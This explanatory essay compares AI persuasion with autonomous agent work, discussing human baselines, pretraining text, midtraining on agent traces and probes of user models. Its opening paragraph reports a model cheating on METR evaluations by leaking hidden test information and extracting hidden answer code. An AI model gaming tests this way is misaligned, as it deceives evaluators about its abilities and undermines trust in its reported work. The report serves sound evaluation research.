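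Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task, the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. Finding these exploits takes skill, but not the skill METR meant to measure. A model that cheats on a test may also cheat when it does real work.

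### What "unreliable" means in December 2026

On METR's coding and optimization tasks, language models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks, and they can complete some jobs that take several working days. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, meaning that it would probably fail at software jobs longer than that.

An agent can still be unreliable in the sense that it fails often, and a 50% success rate is far too low for anyone who has to depend on the result. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. But a model that averages 50% can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.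 Running it again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed. A user who learns which tasks a model can always do may get dependable work from it despite its mediocre average.

Because agents are unreliable, someone also has to check their work, and the time this takes varies enormously between tasks. A researcher who delegates a three-hour coding task may need only a few minutes to see whether the new code passes its tests. But finding out whether an agent chose a good research direction may require doing the research.

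## Are persuasion and autonomous work compared with the same kind of people?

The claim that models are better than humans at persuasion and worse at autonomous work uses a different human baseline for each skill. In persuasion experiments, a model usually reaches human level when it shifts opinions as much as a group of people does on average, counting the conversations that didn't change anyone's opinion. Agents are usually compared only with people who finished the task. On most of METR's tasks, for example, only successful human attempts set the standard that the model must meet to pass.

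How capable an AI looks depends heavily on whether it is measured against people or against a fixed success rate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI won over 48% of the listeners who initially opposed a policy, while groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34%. The AI did better than the people, but if converting an opponent were one of METR's tasks, a 50% success standard would count that task as beyond the AI.

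### Who the people are

The live-conversation studies of 2025 compared models with ordinary online participants. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison group was 132 crowd workers, chosen to represent the British population, who earned £12 an hour and had no notice of the topics and no practice. METR's contractors are professionals with about five years of relevant experience, and METR reports that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A model that was better than 80% of adults at both persuasion and programming would be more persuasive than the average crowd worker but worse at programming than the average professional programmer. Its persuasion would look superhuman only because the comparison group was weaker.

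Researchers have since tested expert persuaders, who also lost to the AI, so that objection is no longer a strong one. The debaters had competed for an average of 8.9 years and held about five practice conversations each before the experiment, though nobody told them how persuasive they had been. The canvassers had a week's notice of the issues. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from the spread of results within each group that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. In 71% of their conversations, the humans reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. The AI led those conversations by 6.0 points, so the humans did not lose because they tried to recite facts faster than a machine.

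Weak opponents alone therefore can't explain the persuasion result. The researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might still do better than debaters and canvassers, but anyone who thinks so now needs to provide evidence.

The persuasion experiments may now compare models with stronger people. METR's contractors are skilled, but they are new to the code they work on, which slows them down a lot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a small test on real problems from METR's own software, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A maintainer fixed one bug in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. Another problem took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes. The agents' success rates fit the contractors' times but were worse than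 the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon measured against contractors would be 7 to 24 minutes measured against maintainers.

Published standards help readers notice such differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also describe the resources those people could use and any differences between their test and the model's. If there was no human comparison, the report should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found noticeable departures from these criteria.

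METR and Hackenburg et al. publish most of this information about their own participants. But the standard applies to each test separately, so researchers can fully describe the participants in two tests without the two groups being comparable.

### What happens to human failures

Professionals made roughly 460 attempts at METR's main set of tasks. METR used 286 successes to set the task lengths and left out the failures, partly because measuring how people's success rises with time would have taken many more attempts. It also judged that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or an interruption. The pay encouraged some of these failures. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times, so someone who got stuck could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and starting another task.

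For seven research tasks, people instead had eight hours to get the best score they could, and they could use AI tools. The pass mark is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

Leaving out people's failed attempts makes models look worse, partly by shortening the official length of hard tasks, since the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. METR acknowledges this bias and expects it to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the contractors succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 15 to 18 hours.

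It also hides how often the professionals failed. When METR applied its method to the contractors, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that horizon artificially low because of the pay scheme.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum analysis, uses the same data to ask when a model is more reliable than the contractors. Both groups have a success curve of the kind METR fits, with a 50% horizon h and a steepness β. If the subscript m stands for the model and p for people, the curves cross at a task length t given by

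ln t = (β_m ln h_m − β_p ln h_p) / (β_m − β_p)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and the contractors had one of 98 minutes. Success fell faster with task length for GPT-5 (β of about 0.82) than for the contractors (0.55), and the curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones. By Claude Opus 4.5, the model's curve was almost as flat as the human one. Calculating the crossing point involves dividing by the difference between the two slopes, which was then close to zero, so the result was 444 billion minutes. That figure is meaningful only in that it puts the model ahead at every task length METR tested.

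That conclusion depends on how hard the contractors tried. The curve fitted to their results puts their chance of completing a 16-hour task at 22%. If better-motivated people had a 50% chance, Opus 4.5 would lead only on tasks shorter than about 36 minutes. Nobody has measured how better-motivated people would do, so we can't tell from the data whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of professionals on nearly everything or on very little.

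### Tasks that nobody timed

The longest tasks often have no human performance to compare with. In METR's January 2026 set, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, compared with six of the 14 in the previous set.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows how much estimates of human completion time can change a result. Its author runs a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and couldn't afford to pay people to solve them, so he asked four language models how long a median AI researcher would take. On those estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 38 hours. His own estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times shorter. Adjusting all the times to match his would reduce the horizon to between 5 and 13 hours. The doubling time changed much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7.

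Even accurate human times are an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. One possible reason is that contractors recorded by METR on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer without making the work harder.

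### Whether the medium suits them

Both kinds of test take place in text, where language models are strongest. This may put the debaters and canvassers at a disadvantage, since they normally persuade by speaking. A test by voice might narrow the AI's lead, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies that give a reason not to expect a large change. In those studies, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive.

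METR's contractors work in the same computing environment as the agents, and an agent can solve nearly all the tasks by typing commands and editing files. Agents did far worse when they had to operate software through a screen or web pages. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that, as of March 2025, the best horizon for this kind of work was about 50 times shorter than in other fields. On one of the two tests involved, inaccurate mouse clicks caused three quarters of the failures that the test's creators examined. Office workers hardly notice clicking, so a comparison built around ordinary desktop software would have put agents much further behind people than METR's did.

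### Whether time and cost are equal

Speed helps a model in persuasion experiments. The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at their pace. But agents get no credit for being faster than people under METR's pass marks. An agent that repairs a program in ten minutes scores the same as one that takes three hours, as long as both stay within the test's limits.

Cost isn't equal either. METR usually lets a model use enough text for its success rate to stop rising. Another of its notes, METR (2026) on metrics of model ability, describes this as roughly equivalent to scoring the model at a high level of spending. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their horizons, the newest ones could become less competitive with human workers even as the chart improves.

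One experiment compared people and agents at equal cost. In a July note on what it calls the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run and looked for the budget at which agents and people would produce equal improvement, and above which people are the better value.

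The break-even budget was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress at any budget. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain cost $1,000 in human work, the break-even budget for Opus 4.8 would drop to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. METR also charged the agents for their experiments, which made up most of their spending, but did not count the contributors' smaller computing costs. The agents were also compared with a strong group, since ten of the contest's 38 contributors had produced 90% of the total speedup.

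### The same questions asked of both skills

The table sets the two skills side by side on matched questions. "Unknown" means that none of these experiments provides the comparison.

| How does AI compare with people? | Persuasion in typed conversation | Autonomous work |
|---|---|---|
| Against a median adult | Ahead by 8.2 points, using representative crowd workers (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Unknown |
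| Against a specialist | Ahead by 4.6 points of debaters and 5.9 of canvassers (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Usually level or ahead on coding and optimization (Kinniment and colleagues), behind at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America) |
| At equal speed | Level with coached debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Unknown |
| At equal cost | Unknown | Behind on budgets above roughly $2,300 to $3,300 in one contest, for the two best models tested (METR) |

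METR's results don't show how models compare with the median adult, because METR hires professionals for its human comparisons. Most adults can't program, so models probably passed the median adult at METR's software tasks years ago, perhaps before they could out-argue one. The median adult probably stayed ahead for much longer at booking a trip or tidying a spreadsheet through ordinary software. Whether models overtook people at persuasion first would therefore depend as much on which tasks were tested as on which people were.

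The equal-cost cell for persuasion is empty because the experiments did not match budgets. A canvasser at £140 an hour costs about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, and generating a few thousand words with a model surely costs less. But a fair test would also let the human side spend its budget well, perhaps on research or several cheaper persuaders, which could change the result.

Only the specialist row has evidence for both skills, and it gives some idea of which came first. When human failures are counted, OpenAI's o3 was about level with METR's contractors in April 2025, and GPT-5 had passed them by August. The experiments against expert persuaders began in October 2025, too late to show when models caught up. But in the debating study by Belluzzo and colleagues, experienced debaters tied with Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, when the best agents had horizons of minutes. This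 suggests that models reached specialist level in persuasion about a year before they did in autonomous work, or earlier still if METR's contractors gave up too easily. The estimate is rough because winning a judged debate is not the same as changing someone's mind.

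## Does pretraining text contain more argument than action?

Pretraining text contains far more argument than action, and the shortage of recorded action probably did hold early agents back. It is less clear that the abundance of argument made models persuasive. The explanation is that a model learns best what is common in its training text, and that people publish a great deal of finished persuasion, such as advertisements, reviews, editorials and speeches, but rarely the work behind a result. That work includes what someone looked at, tried, got wrong and corrected. For example, a politician's speech ends up online without its discarded drafts, and a programmer uploads the repaired code without a record of the two hours spent looking for the bug.

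### What kinds of text the web contains

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that typically supplies most of a model's pretraining text, and the researchers had already removed junk and duplicates. A large language model labeled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model trained on those labels sorted the rest. On pages where the large model was confident, the small one chose the same format about 92% of the time.

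Grouping the formats by apparent purpose gives rough totals, since none of them is "argument." The table also shows what remains after two quality filters, which developers use to choose which pages to train on. FineWeb-Edu favors pages with educational value, and DCLM-fasttext favors pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Apparent purpose | Formats included | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
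|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion and reviews | Product pages, organizations' news and "about" pages, spam and ads, user reviews | 20.7% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Opinion and discussion | Personal blogs, comment sections, essays and other nonfiction | 37.8% | 34.3% | 49.4% |
| Instructions and help | Tutorials, question-and-answer forums, customer support, documentation | 5.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

Unfiltered text contains more than three times as much promotion as instruction, but text that has passed through either filter contains slightly less promotion than instruction. Opinion and discussion make up at least a third of the text in every column, so they still far outweigh instruction after filtering. If models learn persuasion from examples, they probably learn more of it from blogs, comment threads and essays than from advertising.

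These totals are a poor measure of argument. Someone blogging about a holiday usually isn't trying to convince anyone, and a product page may only list measurements. News and academic writing, which the table leaves out, contain plenty of argument. Counting argument properly would mean judging whether each writer was trying to change someone's mind, which the audit didn't include.

None of the 24 formats covers action traces. This suggests that traces are rare, but it doesn't show that there are none, because the researchers merged uncommon formats into larger ones. Instructions are not a substitute for traces. A recipe gives only the steps that work, in the right order, whereas a trace would include the cook noticing that the sauce had split and fixing it.

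### How scarce action traces are

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), reports that pretraining collections, including NVIDIA's own, usually contain almost no agent interactions. Nobody seems to have published a count of agent interactions in a general pretraining collection.

The public datasets that researchers use to fine-tune agents give some idea of how much action data exists. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) merged 13 of them into what was then the largest public collection for training agents, with about 1.3 million traces. Most of these traces are very short. About 1.05 million come from one synthetic dataset that averages 1.3 rounds of action and response, and another 100,000 come from a dataset that averages a single round. The four datasets that average more than 15 rounds hold about 19,000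 traces in total. The dataset of human demonstrations on real websites has about a thousand.

The collection's published tables count traces rather than tokens, so its size in tokens can only be estimated roughly. Singhal and colleagues' own traces average a little under 40,000 tokens, and those in *SWE-Universe* (2026), a collection of 500,000 successful coding runs, average 60,000. At those lengths, 19,000 traces would contain about a billion tokens. The product pages alone in Wettig and colleagues' sample contain 23 billion, and the web collections that developers actually train on contain trillions.

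Song and colleagues blame incompatible formats rather than a lack of data. Each dataset records actions in its own way, so researchers have had to write new software for every combination of dataset and agent. After they converted everything to one format and fine-tuned models on it, scores rose by about 20% on average over the original models, so the existing traces had been underused. But a billion tokens can be enough for fine-tuning and still be a negligible part of pretraining, so this result doesn't rule out a shortage in pretraining data.

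They also point out that recorded runs are limited by what existing agents can do, since an agent that can't finish a long job can't leave a record of finishing one. People had not published many such records either, so traces of long tasks were scarcest when agents were least capable.

### Commits, bug threads and game records

Software is the biggest partial exception, because programmers keep unusually detailed public records. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, they propose changes through pull requests, which combine the new code with a description and often a discussion. Singhal and colleagues gathered 12.1 million accepted pull requests. Their training mixture draws on 217 billion tokens of this material, compared with 39 billion tokens of agent traces.

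A pull request leaves out most of the work behind a code change. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) explains that it shows which files changed but not how the developer found them, what they read before editing, or how a failed test changed the plan. Build logs record the computer's output but not what the programmer did in response.

Bug threads and troubleshooting forums preserve more of the failures. Someone posts an error message, lists what they have tried, follows a suggestion and reports that it didn't work. These exchanges come closest to ordinary action traces, though people choose which attempts to mention and often stop posting once the problem is solved. Question-and-answer forums make up only 0.8% of the text in Wettig and colleagues' sample, although some troubleshooting will be in the larger category of comment sections.

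Game records can be complete traces. Chess notation, for example, lists every move, including the blunders, and the result. But chess players act within fixed rules and can see the whole board, so a model can learn little from their games about searching an unfamiliar program for a fault. The audit has no separate figure for game records.

Even the useful records were often too long for pretraining. Developers usually pretrain models on passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens because longer ones take more computation. The history of a software project can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A model trained on such a history only in short pieces has little chance to learn how an early mistake led to a repair much later.

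### Whether persuasive text is what makes models persuasive

The mix of training text affects what a model learns. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on 29 billion tokens each, changing the proportions of different kinds of page. They tested skills such as academic knowledge and common sense, but not persuasion. When they chose topics to suit a test of academic knowledge, which meant raising science and technology from 4% of the text to 26%, the score on that test rose from 30.3% to 32.3%, but the score on a common-sense test fell from 57.5% to 52.7%. When they instead chose formats to suit the common-sense test, which meant raising tutorials from under 4% of the text to 20%, the common-sense score rose from 57.5% to 60.6%.

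The best evidence on persuasion comes from comparing models of different sizes. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25,982 American adults gave their opinions on policy issues such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. Some first read a message of about 200 words, written by a person or by one of 24 language models, while a control group read nothing. The models ranged from 70 million parameters to the much larger GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned all 22 openly available models on the same 10,000 general instruction-following examples, so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison.

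A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. The effect grew by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm). Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion therefore adds no more than going from 0.7 billion to 7 billion, despite the vastly greater cost. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human-written messages. The curve that fit the data best flattened even faster, predicting that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than a point over one with 300 billion.

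Larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they were better at completing the task. The researchers scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive at all. After they adjusted for this score, the researchers found no statistically significant association between size and persuasion. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they couldn't gain more from better task completion. The researchers warn that they didn't design the experiment to establish this explanation, and some other ability that grows with size could be responsible.

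These results support part of the argument from pretraining text. A model fine-tuned only on general examples could match human-written political messages. In a pilot test, the same modest fine-tuning was enough for one model to match Meta's own instruction-trained version of it. So most of the skill must have been in place before any specialized training. A 200-word argument is also the kind of finished text that people publish.

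But the study gives little reason to think that exposure to rhetoric mattered. The amount of pretraining text predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters did, though this is weak evidence because models from the same family mostly trained on similar amounts of text. The style of the messages is more informative, since none of emotional language, moral language, length or readability predicted how persuasive a model was. If models had succeeded by learning techniques from advertisers and speechwriters, we might expect at least emotional language to have predicted persuasiveness.

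Pretraining may instead supply broad factual knowledge and the ability to write clearly about it. The later experiments with live conversation also suggest this, because a model's persuasive effect there rose with the number of checkable claims it made. A model could use figures from a neutral encyclopedia article on prison sentences to argue for either side. If so, removing every advertisement and editorial from the training text might make a model only slightly less persuasive, as long as it could still follow an instruction to argue for something. Testing this directly would require training otherwise identical models with and without persuasive text and measuring how much each one changes people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of their models but not the mix of training text, so their experiment doesn't test this.

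If this account is right, the amount of argument online matters less than the explanation based on pretraining text implies. A model can use knowledge written down for some other purpose directly in a persuasive message, but knowing facts about a program is less help to an agent that has to find out which file is broken and notice that its first repair has failed.

### Adding traces before post-training

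Developers have tried to fill the gap with midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model keeps predicting text but reads more specialized material. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that people learn by seeking out information and intervening in the world, while language models passively predict words. A model reading someone else's action trace is still only predicting words, so if passivity were the whole problem, adding traces wouldn't make it a better agent.

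Adding agent traces does help. The clearest evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who midtrained one copy of a model on 100 billion tokens that included agent traces and a second copy on the same number of tokens without them. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then received the same fine-tuning. The table shows their scores on SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart, which test real software repairs, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

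| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With traces | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, traces account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained, though they made up only about a tenth of the mixture. The rest was mostly ordinary software material, such as pull requests and whole projects, which did little for these scores without the traces. The Terminal-Bench scores are noisier. After a shorter round of fine-tuning, neither midtrained copy beat the copy with no midtraining on that test.

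All three copies later received 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning aimed mainly at agent work, so even the model without midtraining saw plenty of traces before its test. The gain of a few points therefore measures the benefit of seeing some traces earlier. Going from almost no traces to many could have a considerably larger effect.

Traces can be synthetic rather than recorded from real work. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a research agent at the Chinese company Alibaba on about 300 billion tokens, most of them synthetic. They turned facts from the web into difficult questions, then had a language model write a plan for each question and choose the first search, without running it. About half of these plans were sound, and filtering raised the share to 82%. The researchers also turned old agent runs into series of choices. A model wrote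 several alternative actions for each step, and the training text listed all the options, stated which one the agent had taken and gave the real result.

After identical fine-tuning, the models with this extra stage scored about 6 points higher on average across four tests of research and expert knowledge. The result held for three sets of fine-tuning data. It is less conclusive than the NVIDIA experiment because the comparison models received no extra training in place of this stage, so some of the gain could come from training on more text of any kind. In a separate series of runs, returns diminished sharply. The average score rose from 54.2% to 62.2% over 315 billion tokens, and nearly half of that gain came from the first 15 billion. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller model, which improved by more than 6% overall over 340 billion tokens, with a large part of the gain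 coming early.

The form of the text seems to matter as well as the amount. *daVinci-Dev* rebuilt pull requests to look more like work in progress, putting the problem first, then the files a developer would have needed to read, then the edits in order. This produced 68.6 billion tokens, to which the project added 3.1 billion from agents working in real software environments, where they saw test results and error messages. The resulting models did better on SWE-bench Verified than those trained with Kimi-Dev, an earlier method that used about twice as many midtraining tokens. The two methods differ in several ways, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to the reconstructed order.

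Scarcity was therefore part of the cause, but these experiments probably overstate its role. Models wrote most of the traces, often models that were already capable agents. A student model trained on them learns from a stronger teacher as well as from a kind of text it had lacked. The NVIDIA comparison can't separate these two effects, because the copy trained without traces lacked both. Traces from people of ordinary skill would make a better test, but almost nobody records them at this scale.

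Ten thousand general examples were enough to train a pretrained model to write political messages as persuasive as human-written ones, while developers of coding agents now add hundreds of billions of tokens before fine-tuning begins. Writing a 200-word message is a much smaller job than repairing a large program, but even allowing for that, pretraining left much less to do for persuasion.

A shortage of traces also helps explain why agents improved so quickly once they became useful. When an agent can finish longer tasks, developers can train the next model on records of it doing so. Singhal and colleagues had over a million traces by 2026, including runs by earlier models that they had judged not good enough for fine-tuning. However, reinforcement learning on agent tasks expanded in the same period and would also have sped up progress.

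## Does predicting text teach a model how readers will react?

Predicting text seems to teach a model something about readers, but there is little evidence that this is what makes models persuasive. Text often records a message together with the reply to it, as in forum threads, interviews and the dialogue in novels, and a model in pretraining has to predict both. The reply depends on what its writer already believed and how the message struck them, so a model that can estimate those things will predict the reply better. The hypothesis is that the model could later use the same knowledge to persuade.

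### A worked example

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, posters award a mark called a delta to comments that change their view. *ARGUS* (2026) reproduces a thread in which the poster argued that "be yourself" is useless advice. A commenter answered that several people had given them this advice before they understood it and began to act more naturally on dates. The poster replied that the comment had changed their view.

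Suppose a model has read to the end of the comment, and that the announcement of a changed mind is a single token. Such announcements are rare. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) analyzed social and political threads from the forum and counted 7,254 of 864,890 comments, or 0.84%, as having changed the poster's view. If the model had learned only this frequency, the announcement would add −log 0.0084, or 4.8, to its loss. A model that recognized the comment as a good answer to the poster's objection might give the announcement a probability of 20%, which would add only 1.6.

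If the poster had remained unconvinced, the bolder prediction would have added 0.22 to the loss instead of 0.01. Raising the probability to 20% therefore lowers the average loss only if more than about 6% of similar comments change minds. Training rewards a model for telling persuasive comments from unpersuasive ones, and predicting that every comment will succeed would raise its loss.

However, even a perfect forecast of which comments earn a delta would reduce the model's loss by an average of only 0.05 nats per comment compared with guessing from the overall frequency. That is about the loss on one token to which the model gave a probability of 95%. The model can learn more from the other words in the poster's reply. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view, posters who revise it, and posters who concede a good point without changing their minds. Predicting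 which of these a poster will do takes a more detailed guess about that person than predicting a delta does.

### Language models as agent models

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how such guesses could arise. Writers have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and then write. A model sees only the writing, but the writing comes from many different people, and predicting how a document continues requires some idea of who is writing it. The reasoning can be put as a formula:

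p(next words | text so far) = Σ p(next words | writer, text so far) × p(writer | text so far)

The sum is over the kinds of writer who might have produced the text. If a review opens with a complaint, for example, its writer is more likely to be a dissatisfied customer, and so more likely to complain again.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote them. By the fifth statement, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, no method could do noticeably better, because some authors who believe both will happen to draw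 all five statements from one set. Setting the internal state to the average for one type of author made the network produce that type's statements 89% of the time.

Similar results hold for real text. Andreas describes an earlier network trained to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable, although the training text did not include the star ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. The network had no other training, so these results can be attributed to learning to predict text.

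Accounts like this one are often called simulator accounts because they treat a language model as a system that can imitate many writers and has no single set of beliefs. The experiments concern writers, but the theory also applies to readers, because in a conversation the person who reads one message writes the next.

A persuader could use three separate abilities: representing a reader, which means carrying information about them such as their age or what they already believe; predicting how the reader will respond to a particular message; and choosing words to cause a reaction, by comparing possible messages and sending the one most likely to work. Text prediction trains a model to represent people and predict their reactions fairly directly, but it teaches the choice of words only by imitation. Over 99% of the comments in Dönmez and Falenska's data earned no delta, so a model that imitated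 the typical comment would be imitating one that didn't persuade.

### Signals inside the model

To look for representations of readers, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with 94% to 98% accuracy.

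Those figures are weak evidence. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the words and short strings of letters in the same conversations, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time without using a language model. Other models had role-played the users, and their wording revealed the attribute. Garg concludes that the probes neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

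Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, because they used many real conversations and tested whether the information affects what a model does. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about its user and compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers. They inserted these numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, and trained the compression until the copy gave similar answers. Altering the numbers changed what the model inferred about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, an edit aimed at a particular attribute changed the answer 78% of the time, versus 13% for a random edit of the same size.

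The edits also affected behavior. Lowering the user's inferred income led to cheaper travel suggestions, and changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused a harmful request. The edits were imprecise and changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, but the model evidently uses a representation of its user. All three models in the study had been through post-training, so pretraining alone may not explain these results.

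A model can represent someone's income without being able to predict how they will respond to an argument. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, came closer to testing that ability by training probes to track the course of a persuasive conversation. They applied the probes to real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one failed appeal, the estimated chance of success dropped sharply when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that", but rose again at "Have a nice day!" because the probe misclassified politeness as agreement. Across the whole set, the probe was most accurate in the middle of the conversation, around when listeners were making up their minds. This shows that a model detects a reaction once it appears in the text, which is easier than predicting one.

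### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. In the classic test, someone puts an object in one place, leaves, and doesn't see it moved to another. The test-taker must predict where that person will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski that used 40 newly written stories to prevent models from relying on memorized answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

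Small changes to the stories revealed weaknesses. In one standard version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Later work traced many such errors to a poor grasp of the physical situation rather than difficulty with beliefs. A model that doesn't infer that the person can see through the bag will give the wrong answer even if it reasons well about minds.

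Newer results are more favorable but still mixed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with downloadable weights. According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), sensitivity to what a character knows increased with model size, but the statistics of language did not fully account for how people respond. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, though changes in format can still cause errors. It also describes probes of two smaller models that could separate what a character believes from what the reader knows to be true.

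The same overview distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting someone's mental state in words) from functional theory of mind (behaving in line with that prediction). Models that have the literal kind don't always show the functional kind, which persuasion would require.

### Persuading a target whose views are hidden

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game that a persuader can win reliably only by working out what the target knows and wants. The target chooses between three policy proposals, each with three effects. A proposal about AI, for example, might affect safety, speed of development and public trust. The target likes some effects and dislikes or doesn't care about others. There are nine facts about these effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target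 to pick a particular proposal. Revealing the right two facts achieves this, but revealing everything leads the target to pick a different proposal.

The target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal according to the facts it had. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the others, the persuader had to ask. Two of the nine facts help the persuader, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference, so someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

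P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that the remaining picks include both helpful ones. The probability peaks at 7.5%, at six facts.

The 124 human participants won 29% of the games in which they had to ask about the target's knowledge and values, while OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than chance. When players could see this information, o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the target program with people. Some played a role with assigned values, and others used their own.

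| Target | Could the persuader see the target's knowledge and values? | Games won by people | Games won by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | No | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Yes | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | No | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Yes | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | No | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | Yes | 54% | 94% |

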